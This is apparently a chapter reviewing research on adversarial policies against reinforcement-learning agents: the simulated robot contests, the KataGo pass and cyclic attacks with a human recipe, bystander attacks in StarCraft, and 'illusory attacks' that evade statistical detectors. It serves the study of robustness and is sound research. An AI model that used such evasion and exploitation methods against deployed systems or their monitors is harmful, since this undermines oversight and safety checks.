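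Self-play works best in games where skill can be ranked on a single scale, so that a player who beats the current champion also beats everyone the champion beats. The policies in You Shall Not Pass can't be ranked this way. The masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner. Gleave compares this to rock-paper-scissors. The cycle may be surprising, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs.

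The victims had also met only the opponents that self-play produced, all of which tried to run, kick or block. An adversary trained from random weights can learn quite different behaviour. A victim that withstands every small change to its usual opponent may still lose to one with a very different policy.

### How weak were the victims?

The abstract describes the victims as state-of-the-art, but Gleave later told Filan that the team had not attacked "any truly state of the art policies". He said the robots were pretty good kickers but not world-class. If they were bad at their tasks, we could learn little about capable agents from their defeats.

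The objection has some merit in Kick and Defend. The kickers often failed to score even against a goalkeeper that moved at random or not at all, which won up to half its games. In *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the three kickers scored against a motionless goalkeeper in only 41% to 61% of games. One of them scored roughly a third of the time against both the adversary and normal goalkeepers.

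The sumo results have a different problem, which is that the wrestlers trained under one rule and faced their adversaries under another. Bansal and colleagues had counted a game as a draw if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, because they wanted to allow attacks that work without contact. Some of the wrestlers' losses might therefore have been draws under the original rule, and two of the three wrestlers lost more often to normal opponents than to the adversaries.

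The paper's clearest result comes from You Shall Not Pass. The runner crossed the line in over 99% of games against random or motionless blockers, and masking shows that it could do the same against the adversary, so poor running is unlikely to explain its failure. But the result concerns only one runner network. Gleave expected agents that look several moves ahead to be much harder to attack, because an adversary would have to fool the network even when it could see the consequences of a bad move. Attacks on Go programs, which look ahead and are far stronger than any human, answer most of this objection.

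### Attackers with better rewards

Later researchers have tried to make the attacks stronger by giving the adversary more guidance than a single reward at the end of a contest. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write the adversary's reward function. In each round, GPT-4o generated four candidates, and the researchers briefly trained an adversary on each. They then prompted it to pick the best candidate from the training results, which became the starting point for the next round, and four rounds were enough. The final reward function for sumo rewards the adversary for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent, and puts more weight on aggression as the adversary's win rate improves.

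In a second stage, Jiang and colleagues looked for critical states, in which a single bad action by the victim does unusual harm. They trained a selector to replace the victim's actions with random ones at a limited number of moments, chosen to hurt its performance as much as possible. In You Shall Not Pass, random actions at the selected moments raised the victim's failure rate from 52% to 79%, while the same number at arbitrary moments raised it only to 57%. The adversary then earned extra reward at critical states when a small change in what the victim observed led to a large change in what it did. This is close to the definition of a classic adversarial example, except that the adversary must produce the change with its own body.

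Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with their own rerun of the original attack. The table shows both results alongside the rates from the original experiments and the replication.

| Contest | Gleave and colleagues | Replication | Rerun by Jiang and colleagues | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 93% | 81% | 68% | 91% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 71% | 51% | 85% |
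| Sumo Humans | 45–88% | 12–70% | 37% | 65% |

The new method clearly beats the rerun, but in the first two contests it only matches the results Gleave and colleagues reported with a plain win-or-lose reward. The original attack seems to depend a good deal on tuning and luck. Gleave and colleagues searched over 100 combinations of training settings and reported the best of five runs against each victim. In the rerun, the adversary in You Shall Not Pass did little better than a normal blocker. A developer who tried the attack once and saw it fail would therefore learn little about whether the victim was safe.

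The higher success rates also do not necessarily mean that the victims were more confused. A reward for unbalancing the opponent can teach ordinary wrestling skills, which win more matches even against a victim that sees everything correctly.

### Attackers outside the contest

An adversary might not need to be the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained adversaries that belonged to neither side. They tested them mainly in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the victims controlled a group of units and had to destroy an enemy group. The researchers added neutral units to the map and trained only those.

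Bystanders have no natural win-or-lose reward, and Peng and colleagues assumed that they cannot see the victims' rewards either. They therefore rewarded two routes to failure, damage to the victims and delay to their task. Since each bystander sees only part of the map, a second network estimated the reward at each step from what the bystanders could observe. Its training loss was

(R − Σ M(o_t))²,

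where M(o_t) is the estimated reward at step t and R is a score for the whole game, which is high if the victims failed and zero if they succeeded. The network thus learned to spread the final result over the steps that led to it.

| Setting | Victims' success without attack | With hostile bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
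| StarCraft, mixed units | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Road junction | 72% | 28% |

These drops are larger than any in the robot contests, and they are caused by agents with no formal part in the task. In one StarCraft setting, retraining raised the victims' success under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their success without an attack from 95% to 35%. A stronger defence called PATROL, designed for two-player games, brought success under attack to 82% in the contest between single soldiers, but that figure fell to 38% after Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

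It is much less clear that the victims were fooled. On the motorway, three hostile cars share the road with three victims and two other vehicles, and a car can delay or damage another by braking in front of it. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum contests partly because even a perfect policy may be exploitable in a task that depends on other people's cooperation, such as driving. The same difficulty applies to Jiang and colleagues' driving results, in which the attack's success rate at a motorway on-ramp rose from 33% to 60%. To tell confusion from obstruction, researchers would have to hide the hostile cars from the victim's network and see whether the victim performed better, as the masked runner did.

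### Measuring how far a policy can be exploited

Other recent work uses trained opponents to test policies rather than to attack them. A policy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its worst possible opponent than it would if both sides played perfectly. Researchers usually can't find that opponent, but any adversary they train gives a lower bound on exploitability.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this test to policies from several two-player training methods, including league training, which pits an agent against a varied pool of opponents, some of them trained specifically to expose its weaknesses. The test fixes each policy and trains a PPO opponent against it until the opponent stops improving. Most of the two-player methods produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained by single-player PPO, but the opponent eventually won more than half its games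 against every policy. None of the methods had come close to a Nash equilibrium. However, an opponent can win more than half its games through better ordinary play, without fooling the policy's network.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tried to build robots that are hard to exploit. In their contest, two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent trying to make the robot fail. The filter checks each action the robot's policy proposes and replaces any that would put the robot in danger. They then trained the policy with the filter switched on, which made the filter part of the policy's environment dynamics.

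The filter is protection deliberately built into the environment. It does not correct the policy's errors, but it blocks many of the actions that would turn an error into a fall. It would presumably have helped Gleave and colleagues' runner, which lost by falling, more than a kicker that never kicked the ball. The strongest opponent in a pool of nine methods had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate against the filtered robot, compared with margins of 54 to 75 points against robots from the other eight methods. Four of those eight had the same filter added only after training, and it barely improved their results. The robot trained with the filter also succeeded in seven of ten attacking trials and seven of ten defending trials against a human.

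But the opponents in the pool had not trained against this robot. Gleave and colleagues' runner was also competitive with its normal opponent, and its weakness appeared only after an adversary had trained against it for 20 million time steps.

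## Beating superhuman Go programs with legal moves

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Unlike the simulated robots, it looks ahead before acting, and it plays far better than any human. Their adversary could influence KataGo's input only by placing a stone or passing on its own turn.

They attacked the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating in 2022. By their estimate, it plays like a weak professional when it uses only its policy head, without search. Beyond about 128 visits per move, it is stronger than any human. At 512 visits, its Elo rating is more than 600 points above that of the world's top player, and a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. These figures rest mostly on comparisons with the program ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

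### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network, as Gleave and colleagues had frozen their robots' networks, but trained the adversary with a version of KataGo's own training method. They call this version victim-play. The adversary plays against the frozen victim and learns only from its own turns, because learning from the victim's turns would train it to imitate KataGo.

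The adversary also looks ahead with a tree search, which requires a model of its opponent. An ordinary Go program assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way it would itself, but with that assumption the adversary would miss many tricks. Suppose a move wins if KataGo misses the correct reply and loses otherwise, and KataGo misses it 95% of the time. A search that assumes the correct reply will reject the move, while one that models how KataGo actually plays will give it a 95% chance of success.

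The modified search, called Adversarial MCTS (MCTS is short for Monte Carlo tree search), builds a tree of future positions by repeatedly walking down from the current one. At each position x on the way, it picks the next step as follows:

- If it is KataGo's turn, the search feeds the position to KataGo's network and draws a move at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's policy head.
- If it is the adversary's turn, the search goes to the next position c with the highest value of V(c) + α × p(c) × √(n(x) − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

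Here V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions examined so far from c onwards, and p(c) is the probability that the adversary's policy head gives to the move. n(x) and n(c) are the numbers of positions examined from x and from c onwards. The constant α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has seldom tried. The averages and counts exclude unfinished positions where KataGo is to move. After 600 visits, the adversary tends to play the move it has examined most.

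This search predicts KataGo's moves accurately when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when KataGo searches. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The variant helped an early version of the adversary. The final version did just as well with the simpler search, at least against KataGo with up to 128 visits, the most the researchers had enough compute to test.

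The researchers started the adversary's network from random weights, partly because they had ruled out access to KataGo's weights and partly to encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses rather than become a stronger ordinary player. A random player loses almost every game against KataGo, so it learns very little from wins and losses alone. KataGo's training method eases this problem because the network also learns to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end, so it can learn even from lost games.

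The researchers also used a curriculum, a series of gradually stronger opponents. The adversary first played old, publicly available versions of KataGo and moved on once it won more than half its games. The longer of the two main training runs had 28 stages. In the first eleven, the opponents were successively later networks playing without search. In the other seventeen, the opponent was the final network with search that roughly doubled at each stage, from 2 visits to 131,072, and most of these stages required a 75% win rate to move on. The adversary's own network stayed small and needed about 1/48 as much computation per position as the strongest victim.

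### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with about 0.1% of the compute used to train KataGo. It plays terribly by ordinary standards. It secures one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, except for some scattered stones that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo then passes, as players do when they have nothing left to gain. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and the computer scores it as a win for the adversary.

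The result depends on how the computer counts the score. The games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go, under which an empty area scores for a player only if no opposing stones border it. Before counting, the computer removes stones only from areas that the other player provably controls. The adversary's scattered stones aren't in such areas, so they stay on the board and KataGo gets no points for most of its territory, while the adversary's corner counts in full. Two human players would normally agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily.

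Some people therefore suspected that KataGo had passed early because it was following human custom, and that the attack merely exploited a mismatch between two sets of rules. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. The network also receives the rules in force as input, and no other rule set was more common in its training. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that these rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or up to 20% if one includes rule sets that differ only in ways that should not matter here.

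The reply seems right, since KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and had received as input. But the error is shallow. KataGo's mistake is to pass, and the adversary punishes it on the next move, so even a little search should reveal it. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15% with the model of its opponent that took less compute, but was still 88% with the accurate model.

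A simple patch also stopped the attack by letting KataGo pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched version. The patch made KataGo only slightly weaker in ordinary play. Against the original, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits.

### The cyclic attack

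Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo, and it exploited a very different weakness. This one involves liberties, the empty points next to a group of connected stones. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay that explains the attack for a general audience, gives a recipe for human players:

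1. Build a small group inside KataGo's territory, just secure enough to survive.
2. Let KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. Loosely surround the ring from the outside, so that it cannot connect to the rest of the board.
4. Fill the ring's liberties one by one. KataGo often plays elsewhere instead of defending, until it is too late to save the ring.

The ring is usually so large that capturing it decides the game. The table gives the results for the strongest version of the adversary, which always used 600 visits per move.

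| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The patch has a weakness of its own, because in some positions any further move is a mistake and a player who cannot pass has to make one. A separate adversary learned to set up such positions. The cyclic adversary does not rely on this weakness, since it does slightly better against the original version than against the patched one.

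More search helps KataGo, but slowly. Increasing its search from 4,096 visits to 10 million, a factor of about 2,400, cut its loss rate only from 97% to 72%. The 72% comes from just 50 games, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 57% to 84%. KataGo also ran that search in 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits, so the same number of visits with fewer threads might have done somewhat better. Even so, 10 million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its games against professionals.

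The limited benefit makes sense because the search uses the same value head to score future positions and the same policy head to select which moves to explore. If both heads rate the ring as safe, the search will rarely explore lines in which the ring dies, and will give those lines good scores until it reaches the capture itself. That capture can be dozens of moves away, whereas the punishment in the pass attack was only one move away.

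The adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of search; more didn't help and may have made it worse. The attack therefore seems to depend on exploiting KataGo's particular mistakes, with little need to search further ahead than KataGo does. Strange play alone isn't enough, since several simple hand-written strategies did poorly against the patched KataGo, much as robots that moved at random rarely beat the runner.

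### What the value head gets wrong

In a typical game that KataGo loses to the cyclic attack, its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. If such estimates were accurate, KataGo would lose fewer than 1% of the games in which it made them, but with 4,096 visits it lost about 97% of its games against this adversary.

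These are false activations in the sense defined earlier. The feature is the value head, the threshold τ can be 0.99, and the feature should track whether KataGo is going to win. The robot experiments could show only that the victims' activations were unusual as a whole, whereas in Go one can read this specific feature's value at every move and compare it with the result of the game.

Early in a game, the high estimate may be defensible. The value head was trained to predict the results of games between copies of KataGo, and a copy that also treats the ring as safe might never attack it. The estimate could then be accurate for self-play even though it is wrong for this opponent. But the estimate is often still above 99% in the last moves before the capture, when the ring can no longer be saved from any opponent who notices that it can be captured.

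Wang and colleagues also measured the error of KataGo's predictions over whole games. In games the adversary won, the error stayed well above its usual self-play level and came close to that level only in the last 40 to 50 moves. In one game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

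To find where in the network the error arises, the researchers compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and had a gap in the other. The activations for the two positions were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 they differed strongly in a few channels, which are grids of intermediate values like those in the maze-solving network. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same channels in a similar way, which suggests that they are involved in the error. Showing that they cause it would require changing their values and checking whether KataGo's estimate changed too, as the maze researchers did when they steered the mouse.

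David Wu proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information mainly from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network might pass running totals from stone to stone. A stone that receives a total of 3 from the east and has one liberty of its own would pass 4 to the west. This works for a line of stones or a branching group, but in a ring the total can travel round and pick up the same liberties again. The network might then count six liberties after two circuits of a ring that has only three, and nine after three circuits, making the group look much safer than it is.

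Wu tested part of this by editing positions. The misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the group inside remained surrounded. Whether the ring's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the inner group made no difference. The essay had questioned whether the ring shape fully explained the error, because KataGo handles other problems with liberties inside a group. Wu's edits answer this fairly well, since those problems contain no large ring. The edits don't confirm the details of his counting theory, though he was more than 70% confident in its general outline.

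Wu also explained why training had not corrected the error. Small rings are extremely common, and the network handles them well. Large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably arise in fewer than one game in 1,000, and in top professional play only once every few years. A more complicated counting method would have used some of the network's capacity and improved almost none of its games. The adversary produces such a ring in nearly every game, about a thousand times as often. The coverage bound offers no useful guarantee here, because a tiny error rate in training can become a very large one once a policy aims for the error.

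### Why amateurs can beat the adversary

Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. They looked for this kind of cycle, called non-transitivity, because an adversary that was simply better at Go would provide little evidence about false activations. Gleave and colleagues' runners and blockers had formed the same kind of cycle. A player strong enough to beat KataGo by ordinary means would easily beat an amateur, so the adversary must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

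The evidence for the last link in the cycle is good. Tony Wang, who describes himself as a weak amateur, beat the adversary. Novices also beat it during the month that the researchers ran it on KGS, a public Go server.

The game records in FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* show how badly the adversary plays when its trick fails. In the selected games against KataGo with 10 million visits, it wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The board has 361 points, so the larger defeat is close to losing the whole board.

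Such cycles are not surprising among weak players, but Czarnecki and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that games such as Go become more transitive, with fewer such cycles, as players improve. That may still be true of the players that self-play and human competition usually produce. The adversary is a very different player that no one would have encountered without training a program specifically to beat KataGo.

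Timbers and colleagues (2022) reported a similar result at about the same time in *Approximate Exploitability*. They attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. They also used the victim's policy inside the adversary's search and gradually increased the victim's search effort. Their adversary won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman. The result makes it less likely that KataGo is an exception, although the victim was weaker and used far less search than KataGo at its strongest settings.

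### Did the attacker have too much access?

Wang and colleagues let the attacker run KataGo's network on any input but not read its weights. The attacker could therefore study KataGo's responses to boards that no game would produce, which might seem to restore much of the power of input editing.

The adversary's search gives KataGo's network only positions that legal moves could reach from the current one. With access to the network, the adversary can predict KataGo's replies very well, but it still has to reach every position by playing. This access is an advantage over the robot adversaries, which learned only by playing. It is realistic for KataGo because anyone can download a copy, but an adversary that cannot copy its opponent would not have it.

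*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan et al., 2022) describes an earlier experiment that added two stones to the board. By KataGo's estimate at 800 visits, the extra moves barely changed the winning chances. Two cooperating players could reach such a board, but an adversary chooses only its own moves and cannot make KataGo play the poor move that the board implies. The experiment therefore shows that KataGo's network makes errors on nearly normal boards but, unlike the cyclic attack, does not show that an opponent can steer it into them.

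The attack sometimes works even on programs that the adversary had no access to in training. Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary against two other superhuman programs, and it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It won these games even though it chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent was KataGo, which often made its forecasts wrong. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the research team pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be roughly among the best 250 players in the world. The adversary loses to weak amateurs, and it won these games with the same cyclic trick.

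The low rates may be due more to the adversary's training against a different program than to the other programs' defences. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on sample positions and found that all three badly misjudged large rings. He expected an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to win consistently.

The attacks also transferred unevenly between versions of KataGo. The adversary that beat the final network without search did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a very early one. An attack tuned to that early version did poorly against the later ones. A weaker program can therefore resist an attack that defeats its stronger successor, perhaps because it lacks the patterns of play that the attack relies on.

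### A human learns the trick

Stronger evidence came from Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team. He learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games, then played it without computer help. On KGS, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

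Pelrine even won after giving the KataGo bot nine handicap stones. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine probably could not have overcome such a lead through ordinary play.

These wins are good evidence that the attack does not require access to the victim's network during play. Pelrine could see only the board, and he succeeded because the attack is a general plan that does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. But he learned the plan from an adversary that did have access. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and to the researchers' knowledge none of them had exploited the flaw. So a player who knows about the flaw can easily exploit it with very little information, but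 access to the network may have been important for finding it.

### The 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo

For comparison, a match in July 2026 shows how well the best ordinary human play does against KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one, with two handicap stones in every game. According to South Korean and Chinese news reports, he lost the first game by resignation (이데일리, *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패*, 2026), won the second by 4.5 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026), and won the third by 11.5 points (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

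The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Even so, 观察者网 reports that few people in the Go world expected him to win, and that KataGo had won overwhelmingly when it gave other professionals two stones.

Shin did not use the cyclic attack. His two extra stones were worth about 17 points, and he tried to protect that lead by avoiding complicated fights. In the second game he opened with the "flying dagger", a very long standard sequence that uses up a good part of the board, leaving the program less room to catch up. Go programs once handled this sequence badly, but their developers have since dealt with the problem. 羊城晚报 attributes Shin's win to careful play rather than a blunder by KataGo.

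Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo in informal games, using the cyclic trick, years before PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat it. Shin, the best player in the world, played normally and needed a two-stone head start to win a close match, while a strong amateur who knew about a single false activation could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

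Shin and Pelrine played different versions of KataGo, so the gap of eleven stones does not measure exactly how much the trick helps. KataGo keeps training, and since December 2022 a small share of its practice games has started from cyclic positions, so Shin's match does not show whether Pelrine's plan would still have worked in 2026. The match does support the estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human in ordinary play, using games against the top-ranked human instead of a chain of comparisons between programs.

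## What makes an error harder to reach

Adversaries beat the robots and KataGo despite the limits on what they could do, but some attacks worked less often or took more computing to find. Adversaries did badly against four-legged sumo wrestlers and could not use the cyclic attack on a small Go board. The cyclic attack also took about a hundred times as much computing to find as the pass attack. These differences give some idea of how much environment dynamics protect agents and where that protection comes from.

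### How much of the input an agent controls

An adversary influences only part of what its victim observes. In the robot contests, that part is the position of the adversary's joints. Gleave and colleagues expected a victim to be more vulnerable the more dimensions this part has, because several studies had found image classifiers easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions.

In the two sumo contests, a humanoid's joint positions take up 24 numbers in its opponent's observation, compared with 15 for a four-legged ant. The adversaries won 45% to 88% of games against the three humanoids and far fewer against the ants.

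This fits the hypothesis, but the two contests differ in much more than the number of dimensions. An ant may be less likely than a humanoid to fall when confused. The victims' networks also came from separate training runs. The humanoid adversary could not use all 24 dimensions freely, because it lost at once if it fell. A cleaner test would keep the same bodies and vary how many joint positions the victim observes. The masked runner is the extreme case of such a test. Its recovery confirms that control over the input matters, but does not show how vulnerability grows between zero and 24 dimensions.

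Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, concluded that attacks need fewer dimensions than previously believed, but that dimensionality still matters. They attacked self-play policies in two much simpler games, Laser Tag and Simple Push. Some Laser Tag victims were hard to beat, and the Simple Push victims were vulnerable only when the game included a communication channel. The channel may have helped the attacker because physics restricts where a robot can put its joints but has little effect on what message it can send.

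*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an even simpler case, in which the victim observes another agent whose position is irrelevant to its task. A policy that ignored this position would be immune, but the trained policies had not learned to ignore it. The other agent could make them fail, so a small input does not guarantee safety. The same agent also degraded policies it had not trained against.

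Go offers a cleaner example of dynamics blocking an error. Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries on boards from 7×7 to 19×19. Against KataGo with 8,192 visits, the cyclic adversary built its rings and won only on boards of 12×12 or larger. Lack of practice does not seem to be the reason, since 9×9 boards made up 4% of its training games, the same share as 12×12 boards. A small board probably leaves too little room to build a large ring and surround it. Small boards did not protect KataGo from the pass adversary, which won on every board size when KataGo played without search.

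### Partial control over actions

An agent may also lack full control over its own actions. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker who hijacks another agent but meets resistance. At each step, the agent follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its original policy otherwise:

π(a | s) = (1 − ε) × π_original(a | s) + ε × π_attack(a | s).

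They call ε the attack budget. A budget of 1 means full control, as in the earlier robot contests.

The attack can provably change the victim's total reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the fraction of steps the attacker controls, γ is the discount on later rewards, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. This limit is loose in long games. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can never exceed 100, but the limit is 20,000 × ε, which is below 100 only if the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200.

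Another of their bounds implies that the share of time spent in any set of states changes by at most γε/(1 − γ). If that set is F, the set of false activations, and γ = 0.99, an attacker who controls one step in 1,000 can raise the false-activation rate by at most about ten percentage points. Unlike the coverage bound, this one holds even if the attacker visits states that the original policy never visited.

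Liu and colleagues tested partial control in RoboSumo, a wrestling contest between many-legged robots. The table gives the attacker's score against a victim with no special defence, counting a draw as half a win. For comparison, the last column gives results for the six-move lock described earlier under the same budgets, assuming the agent picks at random whenever the attacker is not in control.

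| Attack budget | Attacker's score in RoboSumo | Chance of reaching F in the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 53% |

In RoboSumo, where two evenly matched robots would each score 0.5, the attacker's advantage over that baseline shrinks roughly in proportion to its control, from 0.40 to 0.28 and then 0.09. In the lock, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 keeps less than 1% of its original success rate. A wrong move in the lock is final, whereas a wrestling robot can usually recover from a brief loss of control. Limiting an attacker's control therefore makes an error much harder to reach mainly when the path to it is long and leaves little room for wrong moves.

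The scores do not distinguish attackers that confuse the victim from attackers that wrestle well. But Liu and colleagues also compared an attacker with a budget of 0.2 to a fully controlled one with the same win rate. The victim's observations stayed much closer to normal against the restricted attacker. An attacker can apparently win just as often without pushing its victim as far from ordinary states.

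### Observations that fit together

Environment dynamics restrict the order of observations as well as their content. In Pong, for example, the ball cannot be on the left of the screen in one frame and on the right in the next. If most of the damage from input editing came from impossible sequences, an agent that can change its inputs only through its actions would be fairly safe.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, tested how much damage remains when the edited observations have to form a plausible sequence. Let P be the probability distribution over the victim's sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and Q the distribution with one. The attacker reduces the victim's reward as far as possible while keeping

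KL(P‖Q) = average of log(P/Q) over sequences drawn from P

below a small limit. If the limit is zero, P and Q are identical, and no statistical test can detect the attack from the victim's observations and actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

They illustrate it with a one-step task with two possible starting states, which have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The victim observes the state and picks one of two actions. An attacker that always shows the wrong state reduces the victim's average reward from 1 to 0, but the victim then observes the rarer state two thirds of the time instead of one third, which reveals the attack. A perfect illusory attack shows the wrong state every time the rarer state occurs and half the time when the more common one occurs. The victim then observes each state exactly as often as it would without an attack, and its average reward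 is 1/6.

They then attacked trained policies in four standard control tasks. Pendulum and CartPole are balancing tasks, and HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated robots that must move forward. The table shows the victim's reward and, in brackets, how much of the unconstrained attack's damage remains under the constraint.

| Task | No attack | Unconstrained attack | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
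|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | −980 (66%) | −1,205 (85%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 11 (over 99%) | 30 (96%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 (67%) | 6 (61%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | −261 (71%) | 679 (16%) |

An automatic detector flagged 96% to 100% of episodes under the unconstrained attack. It flagged fewer than 4% under either kind of illusory attack, about the same as with no attack. In a study of ten people, participants found clips of illusory attacks no more suspicious than clips of normal behaviour.

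The illusory attack was only approximately consistent with the dynamics. Its training penalised observations that differed from those expected under the dynamics, given the previous observation and action, but allowed small deviations. The perfect attack was exactly consistent but involved no training. It showed the victim a mirror image of the true starting state, then simulated how the mirrored system would respond to the victim's actions. The low figure for Hopper therefore shows the limits of one simple method, and a better perfect attack might do more damage.

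Most of the damage usually remains, which seems to count against the claim that environment dynamics keep agents away from states that fool their networks, but the results do not show that networks misread plausible observations. In a perfect illusory attack, the victim's network receives the same kind of input it trained on and may respond sensibly. The victim fails because its observations describe a different system from the one it is controlling, and even a flawless controller would fail given those observations.

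The observations an adversarial policy produces must also be true. The adversary's twisted limbs really were where the runner observed them. An agent whose goal is a learned feature faces the same constraint, unless it can tamper with its sensors. The experiments therefore suggest that a plausible sequence of observations provides little protection by itself, and that much depends on whether the observations match the real state.

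### The cost of finding an error

Even when an error is reachable and controllable, an adversary still has to find it. The table compares the compute used to train the adversaries with the compute used to train their victims, which had no defenses except the patch that stopped KataGo from passing early. A GPU-day is one day of computation on a V100, a chip used to train neural networks. The win rates for the cyclic attack are against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

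| Attack | Adversary's training | Victim's training | Adversary's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot contests | 20 million time steps | 680–1,360 million time steps | 1.5–2.9% |
| Pass attack | 20.4 GPU-days | 15,881 GPU-days | 0.13% |
| Cyclic attack, 65% wins | 750 GPU-days | 15,881 GPU-days | 4.7% |
| Cyclic attack, 94% wins | 1,206 GPU-days | 15,881 GPU-days | 7.6% |
| Cyclic attack, final version | 2,223 GPU-days | 15,881 GPU-days | 14.0% |

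Wang and colleagues intended their figure for KataGo as a lower bound, so the true shares for the Go attacks are probably smaller. The final cyclic adversary played only 1.01 million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million, but its games took a lot of compute because its later opponents examined up to 131,072 positions per move.

These compute figures cover only the training runs that produced the adversaries, and finding a method that works can take much more. Gleave and colleagues tried 100 combinations of training settings, which would have taken longer than any victim's training if each trial had run for the full 20 million steps. The cyclic attack used little compute relative to KataGo's training, but its 2,223 GPU-days would still take about six years on a single GPU, which would deter a hobbyist but not a large company.

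The cyclic adversary's training also shows why the search succeeded at all. In the lock, finding the error is cheap if each correct move brings a visible improvement. The curriculum of gradually stronger opponents played a similar role. A Go expert on the research team studied games from different points in training and found roughly this progression:

- Early on, the adversary beat weak versions of KataGo that misjudged liberties in many kinds of position. It had no consistent strategy that a human could recognise.
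- After about 220 million training steps, it lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties. This beat the final network without search, but almost never worked against 4,096 visits, because the capture was usually only a move away.
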